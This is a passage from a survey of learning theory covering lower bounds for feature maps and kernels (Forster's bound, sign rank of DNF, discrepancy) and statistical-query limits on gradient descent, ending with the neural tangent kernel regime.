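Some classes need far fewer features. Conjunctions on n bits need only the bits themselves and a constant feature, and Ben-David and colleagues note that this embedding has a margin of order 1/n. Other classes need few features but have no large margin. For example, two features, 1 and x, represent all the functions "x is at most i" on the inputs 1, 2, …, N. The perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts a linear rule after each mistake, makes at most 1/γ² mistakes on any sequence of examples that some linear rule separates with margin γ. But a teacher can force about log₂ N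 mistakes on this class by always asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring the answer wrong. So γ is at most 1/√(log₂ N), or 0.22 for N = 2²⁰. The best possible margin for that N is about 0.1.

### From a large margin to few features

A lower bound on the number of features is relevant to kernels, even though a kernel can use infinitely many features. This follows from the random-projection argument, which Ben-David and colleagues base on a lemma of Arriaga and Vempala.

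Start with an embedding that has margin γ. Draw k random directions with independent Gaussian coordinates, and replace every vector by its k components along them, divided by √k. The squared length of any given vector then changes by a fraction γ or more with probability at most 2e^(−γ²k/8). Inner products depend on squared lengths through the identity

4⟨w, φ⟩ = ‖w + φ‖² − ‖w − φ‖²,

so the inner product of two unit vectors moves by γ or more with probability at most 4e^(−γ²k/8). A label can change only if its inner product moves by at least γ. There are MN pairs of a function and an input, and the chance that any of them changes sign is below 1 once

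k > 8 ln(4MN) / γ².

Some choice of directions therefore preserves every label, so dc(H) ≤ O( mc(H)² · ln(MN) ). For 2²⁰ functions on 20-bit inputs and a margin of 0.1, about 23,300 features are enough.

It follows that mc(H) is at least of order √( dc(H) / ln(MN) ). So if a class needs exponentially many features and ln(MN) is polynomial, every kernel for the class has an exponentially small margin. The converse is false. Half-spaces on n bits need only n + 1 features, but Sherstov proved that their best margin is exponentially small (see below). Kamath and colleagues point out that the factor ln(MN) makes the bound useless for continuous inputs, and they know of no way to remove it if the embedding must be exact.

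### Forster's spectral bound

In a paper of 2002, Forster gave a way to bound the dimension complexity of a specific matrix A from below:

dc(A) ≥ √(MN) / ‖A‖.

The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The proof estimates the sum

S = Σ h(x) · ⟨w_h, φ(x)⟩

over all MN pairs in two ways. If all the vectors have length 1, then S ≤ ‖A‖ · √(MN), which one sees by splitting the inner products into coordinates and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For the other estimate, Forster proved that any embedding with r coordinates can be transformed into one with r coordinates and unit vectors in which the squares ⟨w_h, φ(x)⟩² average at least 1/r. Each term of S is the absolute value of an inner product of unit vectors, so it is at least as large as its square. Hence S ≥ MN/r, and combining the two estimates gives the bound.

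If the embedding has margin γ, then S ≥ γMN without any transformation, so margin complexity satisfies the same bound, mc(A) ≥ √(MN) / ‖A‖.

For the parities on n bits, M = N = 2ⁿ. The rows are orthogonal and each has length 2^(n/2), so A stretches every vector by exactly 2^(n/2). It follows that

dc(parities) ≥ 2ⁿ / 2^(n/2) = 2^(n/2).

This is at least 1,024 features for n = 20 and over a billion for n = 60. No kernel separates the parities on 20 bits with a margin above 1/1,024, and the trivial embedding achieves that margin. At this margin, the perceptron's mistake bound is 1/γ² = 1,048,576, which is the number of possible inputs, so the bound is no better than memorising every label.

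Sherstov, in *Halfspace Matrices*, extended the calculation to functions that are only nearly uncorrelated. Suppose H contains d functions whose pairwise correlations under some distribution D are at most 1/d in absolute value. Build a matrix from these d rows in which each input x occupies a number of columns proportional to D(x), with L columns in total. Repeating a column does not change the dimension complexity. The product AAᵀ has L on the diagonal and entries of size at most L/d elsewhere, which gives ‖A‖² < 2L. Forster's bound then yields

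dc(H) ≥ √(dL) / ‖A‖ > √(d/2).

Let sq(H) be the largest SQ dimension of H under any distribution. Then sq(H) < 2 · dc(H)². So H needs many features if it contains many nearly uncorrelated functions under even one distribution D, although the definition of dc(H) involves no distribution. For example, the roughly 3.3 × 10²³ parities of 10 bits among 1,024 are exactly uncorrelated under uniform inputs, and each can be written as a 512-term DNF formula. Any feature map that represents all 512-term DNF formulas on 1,024 bits therefore needs at least 5.8 × 10¹¹ features.

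The inequality also bounds the SQ dimension from above. Half-spaces on n bits need n + 1 features, so their SQ dimension is below 2(n + 1)² under every distribution.

### Most classes of small VC dimension need many features

Parities are hard for both statistical queries and fixed features. Ben-David and colleagues showed that a class can need many features even when a modest sample determines the target well. Their proof counts classes without identifying a particular one that needs many features.

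With labels written as 0 and 1, an N × N matrix has no s × t block of ones if any s rows and t columns have a zero somewhere they meet. For fixed s and t and large enough N, some of these matrices contain more than N^(2 − 1/s − 1/t) ones. Changing ones to zeros cannot create a block of ones, so changing each possible subset of the ones in a matrix with K ones gives 2^K matrices without such a block.

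If s = 2^d and t = d, these matrices have VC dimension below 2d. A class of VC dimension 2d or more can label some 2d inputs in every possible way, so 2^d of its functions label the first d of those inputs 1 and differ from each other on the last d. Those functions and the first d inputs would form a block of the forbidden size.

Few matrices, however, have low sign rank. By a theorem of Alon, Frankl and Rödl from 1985, roughly 2^(O(rN log N)) matrices embed in r dimensions. Comparing the exponents shows that all but a vanishing fraction of the matrices without a 2^d × d block need more than

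N^(1 − 1/d − 1/2^d)

features when N is large. For d = 10 the VC dimension is below 20, while the number of features exceeds N^0.899. If the inputs are strings of n bits, that is more than 2^(0.89n), which is close to the trivial 2ⁿ. The bound has the same form if each predictor may err on a small fraction of the inputs, one that shrinks as a power of N. By random projection, most of these classes also have no embedding with a margin much better than the trivial one.

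The result shows that no general method turns a small VC dimension into a small feature map, but little follows from it about the classes people want to learn. Ben-David and colleagues concede this when they ask "who cares about the vast majority?" if most important classes embed well.

One family in their paper is close to the lines over a finite field that Feldman later used. On the grid of N = p² points (z₁, z₂), 3p features can represent all the lines. For each value c of z₁, let three features equal 1, z₂ and z₂² when z₁ = c, and 0 otherwise. A line contains one point (c, v) with z₁ = c, and the expression

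1/2 − (z₂ − v)²

is positive there and negative at the other points with z₁ = c. So about 3√N features are enough, even if each line loses an arbitrary set of its points, since a negative constant takes care of any missing point. Counting shows that most classes made by deleting points from lines need at least of order √N / log N features. Ben-David and colleagues proved matching bounds of this kind for the projective plane, using a communication protocol for the upper bound.

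### An AND of ORs

DNF formulas are a more natural class than most of those in the counting argument. Razborov and Sherstov (2008), in *The Sign-Rank of AC0*, whose journal version appeared in 2010, proved an exponential lower bound for them. They studied the function

f(x, y) = AND over i = 1, …, m of [ OR over j = 1, …, m² of (x_ij AND y_ij) ],

where x and y have m³ bits each. The matrix with rows y and columns x has sign rank 2^(Ω(m)). With n = m³ input bits, this is 2^(Ω(n^(1/3))).

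If y is fixed, the negation of f is a DNF formula in x. It has m terms, one for each i, and the i-th term requires x_ij to be false wherever y_ij is true. Negating a whole matrix does not change its sign rank, so any fixed features that represent all polynomial-size DNFs must number at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/3))). The fastest known distribution-free algorithm for these formulas uses about that many features, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Any much faster algorithm has to do something other than fit a linear predictor on a fixed map. (In 2026 Patel built the separating class from these same formulas.)

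Forster's bound is very weak when applied directly to f. For random x and y, an OR over m² pairs is false with probability only (3/4)^(m²). With m = 5, f is false on at most 0.4% of the pairs (x, y), so the matrix is nearly constant. Its spectral norm is therefore close to the maximum, and the bound is barely above 1.

The proof gets around this by multiplying each entry by a positive weight, which leaves the signs and hence the sign rank unchanged. Let B be the weighted matrix, and suppose that all but t of its entries have absolute value at least δ. Repeating Forster's two estimates gives

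r ≥ δMN / ( ‖B‖ · √(MN) + δt ).

The task is to find weights that make the spectral norm small while leaving very few entries tiny.

To make the norm small, Razborov and Sherstov start from a theorem of Minsky and Papert. An AND of m ORs, each over 4m² separate bits, is not the sign of any polynomial of degree below m. By linear programming duality, some distribution on the bits makes this function uncorrelated with every product of fewer than m of them. They then replace each bit by a block of bits in x, and y determines which bit of the block to read and whether to flip it. Each product's contribution to the spectral norm of the resulting matrix shrinks exponentially with the number of bits in the product. Products of fewer than m bits contribute nothing because their correlations with the function are zero, so the norm is smaller by a factor exponential in m. The matrix for f contains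 this one as a submatrix once m is larger by a constant factor.

Duality alone allows the distribution to give most inputs probability zero, which would make nearly every entry of B tiny. Most of the technical work goes into finding a distribution that avoids this. Under it, the function is still uncorrelated with all products of up to a constant times m bits, but nearly every input has at least 2^(−O(m)) times its uniform probability. If the blocks are large enough, the reduction in the norm outweighs this factor, which gives the bound 2^(Ω(m)).

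Sherstov and Wu later showed in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC0* that, for any ε > 0, some constant-depth circuits on n variables have sign rank exp(Ω(n^(1−ε))).

### Product and nonproduct distributions

How far apart can SQ dimension, dimension complexity and margin complexity be? Sherstov answered this by comparing them with discrepancy, a standard tool in communication complexity. Let μ be a probability distribution on pairs (h, x). The discrepancy of the matrix under μ is

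max | Σ μ(h, x) · h(x) |,

where the sum runs over the pairs with h in a set H′ and x in a set X′, and the maximum is over all choices of these sets. It is small if positive and negative labels nearly cancel in every such rectangle.

Under a product distribution, h and x are independent, so every target comes with the same input distribution. A nonproduct distribution can give each target its own input distribution, as in Feldman's lower bound for lines. Write disc× for the smallest discrepancy under any product distribution and disc for the smallest under any distribution at all. Sherstov proved that

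√(sq/2) < 1/disc× < (2 · sq)²,

and Linial and Shraibman proved that

mc ≤ 1/disc ≤ 7.2 · mc.

SQ dimension corresponds, up to a polynomial, to discrepancy with one input distribution shared by all targets, while margin complexity corresponds, up to a constant factor, to discrepancy when the input distribution may depend on the target.

One half of the link with SQ dimension follows from dividing the matrix into rectangles. If the SQ dimension under D is d, there are d functions such that every target has a correlation of at least 1/(d + 1), in absolute value, with one of them. Grouping the targets by the function they match and the sign of the correlation, then splitting the inputs for each group by that function's value, gives 4d rectangles. Their sums, with suitable signs, add up to at least 1/(d + 1), so at least one rectangle has a sum of order 1/d² or more in absolute value.

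The table compares three classes on n-bit inputs. The bounds with "order" leave out constant factors.

| Class | Largest SQ dimension under any D | Fixed features needed | Margin complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | 2ⁿ | at least 2^(n/2) | 2^(n/2) |
| Half-spaces | below 2(n + 1)² | at most n + 1 | at least order 2^(n/4)/√n |
| Sherstov's class of small VC dimension | constant | at least order 2^((1−ε)n) | at least order 2^((1/2−ε)n) |

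The bound on the margin for half-spaces comes from a family whose weights are sums of powers of two. Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov had found a nonproduct distribution under which this family is hard for two communicating parties, which makes its discrepancy exponentially small. For any choice of r features with values ±1 that represent all half-spaces using integer weights of size at most W, rW is at least of order 2^(n/4)/√n, so either r or W must be exponential in n.

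The last row of the table comes from Sherstov's *Communication Complexity under Product and Nonproduct Distributions*, which uses the counting result of Ben-David and colleagues. For any ε > 0, that result gives classes of constant VC dimension that need at least on the order of N^(1−ε) features. Their SQ dimension is also constant, because of the upper bound on SQ dimension in terms of VC dimension mentioned earlier. The proof of that bound starts with d functions that are nearly uncorrelated under some distribution D. Any two disagree with probability at least 1/4 on an input drawn from D, so a learner needs at least about log₂ d examples to tell the functions apart. A number of examples proportional to the VC dimension is enough, so d is at most exponential in the VC dimension.

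This class separates statistical queries from fixed features as widely as possible, but only if the learner knows D. By a covering lemma of Haussler's, which Kamath and colleagues also use, a class of VC dimension v has a list of at most (K/ε)^v functions, where K is a constant. The list depends on D, and every target is within error ε of some function on it under D. A learner that knows D can query the target's correlation with each function on the list and output the best match. If v is constant, the number of queries does not depend on N.

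The comparison is uneven for the same reason. The separation is between a learner that knows D and a feature map that must work, without error, for every D. A designer who knew D could use the functions on the list as features, and a linear predictor would then only need to select one. The separation does not provide a single SQ learner for all distributions, and Feldman's lines show that small VC and SQ dimensions do not guarantee that one exists. Patel likewise notes that these stronger separations assume a learner with access to the input distribution.

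### Correlational queries and margins

Nonproduct discrepancy also has a counterpart in learning, which Feldman found while studying evolvability, Valiant's model of evolution as a form of learning. In this model, selection depends only on how well an organism's behaviour agrees on average with the ideal behaviour. Feldman showed in 2008 that the classes that can evolve are exactly those that correlational queries can learn efficiently. The same line of work connects distribution-free weak learning from correlations to margin complexity.

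Suppose a deterministic learner makes k correlational queries of tolerance τ and, for every target in H and every D, outputs a rule whose correlation with the target is at least τ. Then

dc(H) ≤ k + 1 and mc(H) ≤ √(k + 1) / τ.

To prove this, we run the learner and answer every query with zero. Fixing the answers also fixes the queries b₁, …, b_k and the output g, so none of them depends on D or on the target h. For any D and h, if every bᵢ has a correlation of at most τ with h in absolute value, then zero was a valid answer to every query, and g has a correlation of at least τ with h. Otherwise, some bᵢ has a correlation above τ with h in absolute value. In both cases, one of these k + 1 functions, or its negation, has a correlation of at least τ with h.

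Now fix h. A suitable function exists for every D, so von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a single weighted combination that works for all D at once. Its weights have absolute values that sum to at most 1, and it satisfies

h(x) · ( w₁b₁(x) + … + w_k b_k(x) + w_(k+1) g(x) ) ≥ τ for every x.

The queries and the output therefore form a fixed feature map that represents every function in H. The weight vector has length at most 1 and the feature vector has length at most √(k + 1), which gives the bound on the margin.

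A large margin also yields a weak learner. Random projection turns an embedding with margin γ into one with k features and margin γ/2, where k is of order ln(MN)/γ². Averaging the margin condition over D shows that the target's correlations with the k features form a vector of length at least γ/2, so at least one correlation is γ/(2√k) or more in absolute value. The learner queries the same k features for every D and uses the one with the largest absolute correlation to predict slightly better than chance. As long as ln(MN) is polynomial, a class has polynomial margin complexity exactly when it is weakly learnable under every distribution from polynomially many correlational queries of at least inverse-polynomial tolerance.

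Half-spaces have exponential margin complexity, so even learning them weakly from correlations under all distributions takes exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. This proves the earlier statement that no single learner can learn half-spaces from correlations under all distributions. By the bound dc(H) ≤ k + 1, an efficient distribution-free learner that uses only correlations implies a small feature map. None of these results settled whether an efficient distribution-free learner that uses unrestricted statistical queries also implies one.

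The equivalence covers only weak learning. Conjunctions have margin complexity of order n, so correlations are enough to learn them weakly under every distribution. But *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* proved that no efficient learner can reach arbitrarily small error on them from correlations alone. Boosting cannot turn the weak learner into a strong one here, because its reweighted queries also require averages that depend only on the inputs, and a learner restricted to correlations cannot obtain these without knowing D.

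## 2016–2021: When gradient descent is a statistical query algorithm

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, also learns from averages. Each step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average error, and statistical queries can estimate that direction. In the late 2010s, theorists used this fact to turn lower bounds for statistical queries into lower bounds for training, and they found small networks that are hard to learn even from Gaussian inputs. But the argument assumes that the gradients contain some error. With precise enough gradients, gradient descent on a specially built network can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities.

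### Gradients as queries

Write f(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w = (w₁, …, w_p) on the input x, and measure its error by the squared loss, the average of (f(w, x) − y)². The derivative of this loss with respect to the weight w_j is

2 E( f(w, x) · ∂f/∂w_j ) − 2 E( y · ∂f/∂w_j ).

The first average involves only the inputs, and the second is the correlation of the label with a function of the input. If the input distribution is known, gradient descent on the squared loss therefore needs only correlational queries, as Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) note in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*. (Some other losses require general statistical queries.)

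Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates these averages from a minibatch, a set of b random examples drawn for that step. If the derivatives lie between −1 and 1, each estimate is typically off by about 1/√b. A minibatch gradient thus resembles p answers from a statistical query oracle with tolerance 1/√b, and a run of T steps makes Tp queries. Momentum, adaptive step sizes and regularization only change how training uses the answers, so they require no further queries. Query lower bounds hold for every choice of query function, so they apply to any network design.

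For parities of 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, the bound τ²(2ⁿ − 1) comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ queries. A network with a billion weights would need more than 10¹⁵ steps.

### Hard targets for well-behaved inputs

Parities are functions of bits, whereas most networks take real numbers as inputs. In *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) proved that the hardness persists for smoothly distributed real inputs. Their inputs are vectors of n independent numbers from a log-concave distribution, meaning one whose density has a concave logarithm, such as a Gaussian, exponential or uniform distribution.

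Each target function adds up half of the coordinates and applies a periodic wave to the sum. A network with one hidden layer can compute the wave by adding up sigmoids, which are smooth steps from 0 to 1. If the sigmoids have steepness s, the wave repeats about every 4/s, and s√n hidden units are enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

Two such targets, with sets S and T that differ in many coordinates, are almost uncorrelated. Fixing the sum of the coordinates that S and T share only shifts the wave. The sum of the other coordinates in S varies by about √n, which is many periods of the wave, so the shift changes the wave's average by only about 1/(s√n). The same is true for T. Once the shared sum is fixed, the two targets are independent, so their correlation is at most of order 1/(s²n). Exponentially many sets can be chosen so that any two differ enough for this argument to work.

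The theorem concerns an oracle about as accurate as a random sample of t examples, where t is of order s²n. With this oracle, a learner needs 2^(Ω(n))/(λs²) queries to improve on the best constant prediction by even 1/√t, where λ limits how steeply a query function may vary with the label. The theorem covers any loss function whose gradients stay within this limit.

Song and colleagues also trained networks with one, two and four hidden layers on 50,000 examples of these targets, in 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, and kept the best result across several learning rates and batch sizes. Once s√n exceeded about 5, even the best network did no better than predicting a constant. For n = 100, that threshold is about s = 0.5, which is not an especially steep sigmoid.

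The theorem leaves a gap for large batches, as Goel and colleagues point out, because a batch much larger than s²n gives more accurate averages than the theorem allows. They closed this gap for Gaussian inputs with a different family of targets. Choose a set S of k coordinates, and use m = 2ᵏ hidden units, one for each vector v of k signs:

f_S(x) = Σ χ(v) · φ( ⟨v, x_S⟩ / √k ).

Here x_S is the part of x that belongs to S, χ(v) is the product of the signs in v, and φ is the activation function, for example a sigmoid or the ReLU function max(0, z). For k = 2 and ReLU units, the sum works out to

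( |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| ) / √2 = √2 · sign(x₁x₂) · min( |x₁|, |x₂| ),

which is a continuous version of the XOR of two bits.

Changing the sign of one coordinate in S changes the sign of f_S, because it swaps hidden units with opposite coefficients. Any other set T of k coordinates lacks some coordinate in S, and changing that coordinate's sign reverses f_S but leaves f_T unchanged. Both signs are equally likely under Gaussian inputs, so the product of f_S and f_T averages to exactly zero. The rest of the proof is much like the one for parities, except that Goel and colleagues must also show that the functions are not all extremely close to zero.

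With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, there are as many of these targets as parities of 10 bits. In general, learning them to small squared error takes n^(Ω(log m)) correlational queries, even with a tolerance of n^(−Ω(log m)), so polynomially large batches don't help. In a second version of the theorem, the labels are random values of ±1, with probabilities that depend on the output of such a network. This version covers all statistical queries, and therefore any loss that is efficient to compute. Goel and colleagues also report that Diakonikolas and coauthors independently proved a lower bound for correlational queries that is exponential in the number of hidden units.

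For some problems, gradient descent comes close to the best that any statistical query algorithm can do. *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vempala and Wilmes, 2019) shows this for inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere in n dimensions. When gradient descent trains only the output weights of a network with n^(O(k)) random hidden units, the network predicts the target nearly as well as the best polynomial of degree k after n^(O(k)) steps. Any statistical query algorithm with inverse-polynomial tolerance needs n^(Ω(k)) queries to learn polynomials of degree k, so none can be much faster.

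### Assumptions on the inputs alone or the target alone

Shamir's finding that neither a well-behaved input distribution nor a well-behaved target is enough by itself rests on two separate arguments. For well-behaved distributions, the hard targets are again waves. Take the target cos(2π⟨w*, x⟩) with standard Gaussian inputs, and train a predictor of the same form, cos(2π⟨w, x⟩), so that the only task is to find w*. Unless w or w* is close to zero, the squared loss is almost exactly

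1 − exp(−2π²‖w − w*‖²) − exp(−2π²‖w + w*‖²).

The only minima are at w* and −w*, so there are no bad local minima. But the loss is nearly flat everywhere else. At a distance of 1 from w*, it is only 3 × 10⁻⁹ below the plateau, and at a distance of 2, the gradient's length is about 4 × 10⁻³³. In high dimensions, a random starting point is almost certain to be far from both minima.

Shamir's theorem extends this to any periodic function of ⟨w*, x⟩, any network, and a wide range of smooth input distributions. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and w* has length 2r and a random direction in d dimensions. Then, at any fixed setting of the weights, the variance over w* of the gradient of the squared loss is at most about exp(−Ω(min(d, r²))). The variance is this small because the target's frequencies are concentrated near multiples of w*, and for most directions of w* a fixed function has almost none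 of its frequencies there. If the gradients contain errors somewhat larger than this variation, training most likely ends with the same network whatever w* is, unless it runs for exponentially many steps.

For the other half of the result, Shamir fixed a simple target and let the distribution vary. The target is a small network that sums several ReLU units and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The units' weight vectors, which are the columns of a matrix W*, are linearly independent. Some restriction on the algorithm is necessary because a program that always outputs this one target would learn it perfectly. Shamir requires linear invariance, which means that multiplying all the inputs by an invertible matrix M, in both training and testing, must not change the trained network's predictions. Gradient descent has this property if one first whitens the data by applying a linear transformation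 that makes the input coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance.

Suppose an efficient algorithm of this kind learned the target under every distribution. For any other matrix W of the same size with independent columns, there is an invertible M with W = MᵀW*, and hence

Wᵀx = W*ᵀ(Mx).

The network with weights W assigns x the label that the original target assigns to Mx. The algorithm can learn the original target from the inputs Mx, so by invariance it can also learn the new network from the inputs x. It would therefore learn every network of this form under every distribution.

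These networks include the intersections of half-spaces on bits, up to negation. With integer weights, each half-space that an input violates adds at least 1 to the sum, so clipping the sum gives the OR of the violations. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had shown that, if certain random logical formulas are hard to refute, no efficient algorithm learns such intersections distribution-free once the number of half-spaces grows with the dimension. Under the same assumption, every target of Shamir's type has some input distribution under which an efficient invariant algorithm fails. The result for waves does not need this assumption, but it applies only to methods that use inexact gradients.

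### How coarse the gradients must be

The error in a minibatch gradient comes from random sampling, not from an adversary, and the gradient can contain exact information about individual examples. With b = 1 there is no averaging, and Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that SGD can then learn any class that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from random examples. The network has polynomially many weights, and their initial values do not depend on the target. SGD still learns these classes if every update contains an inverse-polynomial error, although an error of this size prevents a statistical query algorithm from learning parities.

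Abbe and Sandon also showed that this universality breaks down when the batches are large. Define the cross-predictability CP of a class as the average squared correlation between two random targets, which is 2⁻ⁿ for parities. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ perturbs each gradient, the trained network has an error of at least

1/2 − (J/σ) · (1/b + CP)^(1/4).

J, called the junk flow, is the total length of the gradient steps when the labels are random. It is polynomial if the network size, the step sizes and the number of steps are polynomial. For parities, a large enough polynomial batch size b therefore keeps the error close to that of random guessing. When b = 1, the bound is vacuous.

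Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, described the transition in terms of precision. They limit each entry of the gradient to values between −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of c, with an error of at most 3c/4. Statistical queries can simulate SGD if

b · c² ≥ C · log(Tp/δ)

for a certain constant C. The simulation makes Tp queries of tolerance c/8 and increases the expected error by at most δ.

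The proof compares batch averages with true averages. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of b independent values between −1 and 1 is off by more than c/8 with probability at most 2 · exp(−bc²/128). Under the condition above, all Tp batch averages are likely to be within c/8 of the true averages. A query answer is also within c/8 of the true average, so it differs from the batch average by at most c/4. Rounding the answer to the nearest multiple of c adds at most c/2, so the total difference is at most 3c/4, which the rounding rule allows.

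If c < 1/(8b), SGD can instead simulate any learner that uses random examples. The reason is that the proportion of a batch with a given property is a multiple of 1/b, so an estimate with an error below 1/(2b) reveals the exact number. The simulation uses these counts to extract one example, bit by bit:

- In each round, it takes a fresh batch and counts the examples that begin with the bits chosen so far. For every later position, it also counts how many of those examples have a 1 there.
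- If several examples match, it chooses the next bit at random, in proportion to the counts.
- If exactly one example matches, the counts reveal all its remaining bits, and the extraction is complete.
- If no example matches, it tries again with a new batch.

The result has the same distribution as an ordinary random example. For uniform inputs and batches of 1,000, about ten bits are enough to narrow a batch down to one match. Once the network has stored enough examples in its weights, it can run any learning algorithm on them, including Gaussian elimination.

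This is consistent with Yang's theorem that parities stay hard when an honest oracle averages each query over a fresh sample. Yang's learner gets the answer to only one yes-or-no query from each sample, whereas a gradient gives the learner answers to p queries about the same batch.

The table shows both thresholds for T = p = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, using the constant from Hoeffding's inequality.

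| Precision c | SGD can simulate any learner if b is below | Statistical queries can simulate SGD if b is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 4.2 × 10⁷ |
| 0.001 | 125 | 4.2 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,250,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |

Single-precision arithmetic has a precision of about 10⁻⁷ for numbers near 1. At that precision, SGD with a batch of a few thousand examples is well within the universal range, so the query lower bounds don't apply. At a precision of 0.01, the same batch size lies between the two thresholds, where the theorems leave the question open. Gradient descent that reuses one fixed set of m examples at every step is also universal if the precision c is below 1/(8m). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly notes that the lower bounds apply most cleanly to noisy population gradient descent, which follows the exact average gradient and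 then adds independent noise.

### Why later work asks about natural networks

The universal networks are very different from those used in practice. Their initial weights encode a program, and other weights serve as memory. Abbe and colleagues use an activation function with five linear pieces, whose flat middle section helps keep stored weights from drifting. Abbe and Sandon state in *On the universality of deep learning* that a network of size n² with O(log n) layers is enough for parities. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) call the construction "highly synthetic".

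If such networks counted, the one that learns parities would already beat fixed features under every distribution, but only because it runs Gaussian elimination.

Lower bounds for SGD on arbitrary networks are also out of reach. Goel and colleagues point out that an unconditional bound would prove P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could find a small network that fits the data, and SGD could simulate that algorithm. For both reasons, later questions concern "natural" or "benign" networks. Abbe and Sandon had suggested studying typical architectures and initial weights next.

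### Plain SGD without the query model

Barzilai and Shamir prove lower bounds for ordinary SGD with its actual sampling error. They consider targets that depend on only a few directions in the input space, and networks whose first layer is linear. For a single neuron, each step adds a multiple of the current input to the weight vector, so after T steps

w_T = w₀ − η · (a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T),

where η is the step size and the numbers a_t depend on the loss. If the a_t were constants and the inputs standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, w_T would follow a random walk with no preferred direction. The cosine of its angle with any given direction would then stay at around 1/√d.

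In real training the a_t depend on the data, but Barzilai and Shamir prove that the cosine stays about this small for roughly 1/g² steps. Here g bounds the size of the exact average gradient when the weights are so weakly aligned with the target. The proof requires that rare examples do not dominate the updates. Barzilai and Shamir's measure of this dominance is a "gradient condition number", which compares the largest possible squared gradient with its typical size.

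One application is to the target sin(⟨u, x⟩), where u has length √d and the inputs are Gaussian. The network has two layers and polynomial width, and it is trained on one example at a time with a loss that rewards correlation with the target. If d is large enough, the loss most likely stays exponentially close to its initial value for exp(d^(1/3)) steps, which is about 10¹³ for d = 27,000. This holds even if the network's activation function is a sine, so that every neuron has the same form as the target.

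For other targets the number of steps is polynomial but can still be large, depending on the information exponent k. This is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which the target correlates with a Hermite polynomial. Hermite polynomials are the standard family of mutually uncorrelated polynomials for Gaussian inputs. SGD needs about d^(k−1) steps, or about d when k = 1, up to logarithmic factors. The target z² · exp(−z²) with z = ⟨u, x⟩ has k = 4, so it takes about d³ steps. Earlier proofs of such bounds relied on correlational queries or on modified versions of SGD, for example with weights confined to a sphere.

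Statistical queries can also make a problem look harder than it is for SGD. Suppose the target is y = x_i, one unknown bit out of d uniform bits. Barzilai and Shamir cite a result that SGD on a simple two-layer network identifies the bit in about log d steps. A statistical query learner instead asks an oracle for the average of a vector of length at most 1, and the answer may be off by a distance of up to τ. The natural query is for the average of yx/√d, which is 1/√d in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. If τ is at least 1/√d, the oracle can return the zero vector. Barzilai and Shamir prove that identifying the target with any queries of this kind takes at least τ²d/2 queries, which is 5,000 for d = 1,000,000 and τ = 0.1.

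Real sampling error does not single out coordinate i in this way. The product yx_i is 1 in every example, while the other products vary at random, so a few dozen examples are enough to identify i. The misleading prediction comes from measuring the error by the length of the whole vector. If each coordinate has its own tolerance, as in the model of Abbe and colleagues, the average of yx identifies i immediately.

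In another of their examples, the task is to find a hidden direction v from noisy copies of the matrix vvᵀ. A query lower bound suggests that the task takes about d² examples, but gradient methods need only about d.

The gradient condition number may help define a natural network precisely. Barzilai and Shamir prove that, in the settings above, it stays bounded for two-layer networks with common activation functions. It becomes infinite for the synthetic network that learns parities, because the gradients of some neurons vanish during training. They leave open whether it is large only for such contrived networks.

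## From 2019: Networks against kernels on Gaussian inputs

A contrived network can run any learning algorithm, but a very wide network of an ordinary kind can do the opposite and train almost as if its features were fixed. Suppose the network has one hidden layer and computes f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), where σ is the activation function. With enough hidden units, gradient descent can fit the sample while moving each weight only slightly from its random starting value, marked with a 0 below. The network then stays close to its first-order Taylor expansion:

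f(x) ≈ f⁰(x) + Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ⁰) σ(⟨wᵢ⁰, x⟩) + Σ aᵢ⁰ ⟨wᵢ − wᵢ⁰, x⟩ σ′(⟨wᵢ⁰, x⟩).

This is linear in the changes to the weights, and the features that multiply them depend only on the starting weights. The inner product of these features is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler described in 2018. In this regime, training amounts to a kernel method, so it cannot learn anything that a kernel method cannot. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, pointed out that many of the new guarantees for wide networks relied on this effect. That left open what networks gain when their features change during training.

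### How many samples a kernel needs

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) studies inputs x distributed uniformly on the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. For large d, each coordinate of x is nearly a standard Gaussian. The main example of a target is a single neuron, σ(⟨u, x⟩), where u is an unknown unit vector. A target that depends on x only through one such projection is called a single-index model.

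Every function on the sphere splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number of independent functions of degree l ≥ 2 is

B(d, l) = C(d + l − 1, l) − C(d + l − 3, l − 2),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first term counts the products of l coordinates, with repeats allowed. The second removes the combinations that reduce to a lower degree because x₁² + … + x_d² is constant on the sphere. For large d, B(d, l) is about dˡ/l!.

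A kernel predictor fitted to m samples is a weighted sum of the m functions K(xᵢ, x), so it lies in an m-dimensional space. Take a target of pure degree l with mean square 1 and rotate it at random. Its rotations spread evenly over all B(d, l) dimensions, so on average the m-dimensional space captures at most a fraction m/B(d, l) of the target. The average squared error is therefore at least

1 − m/B(d, l).

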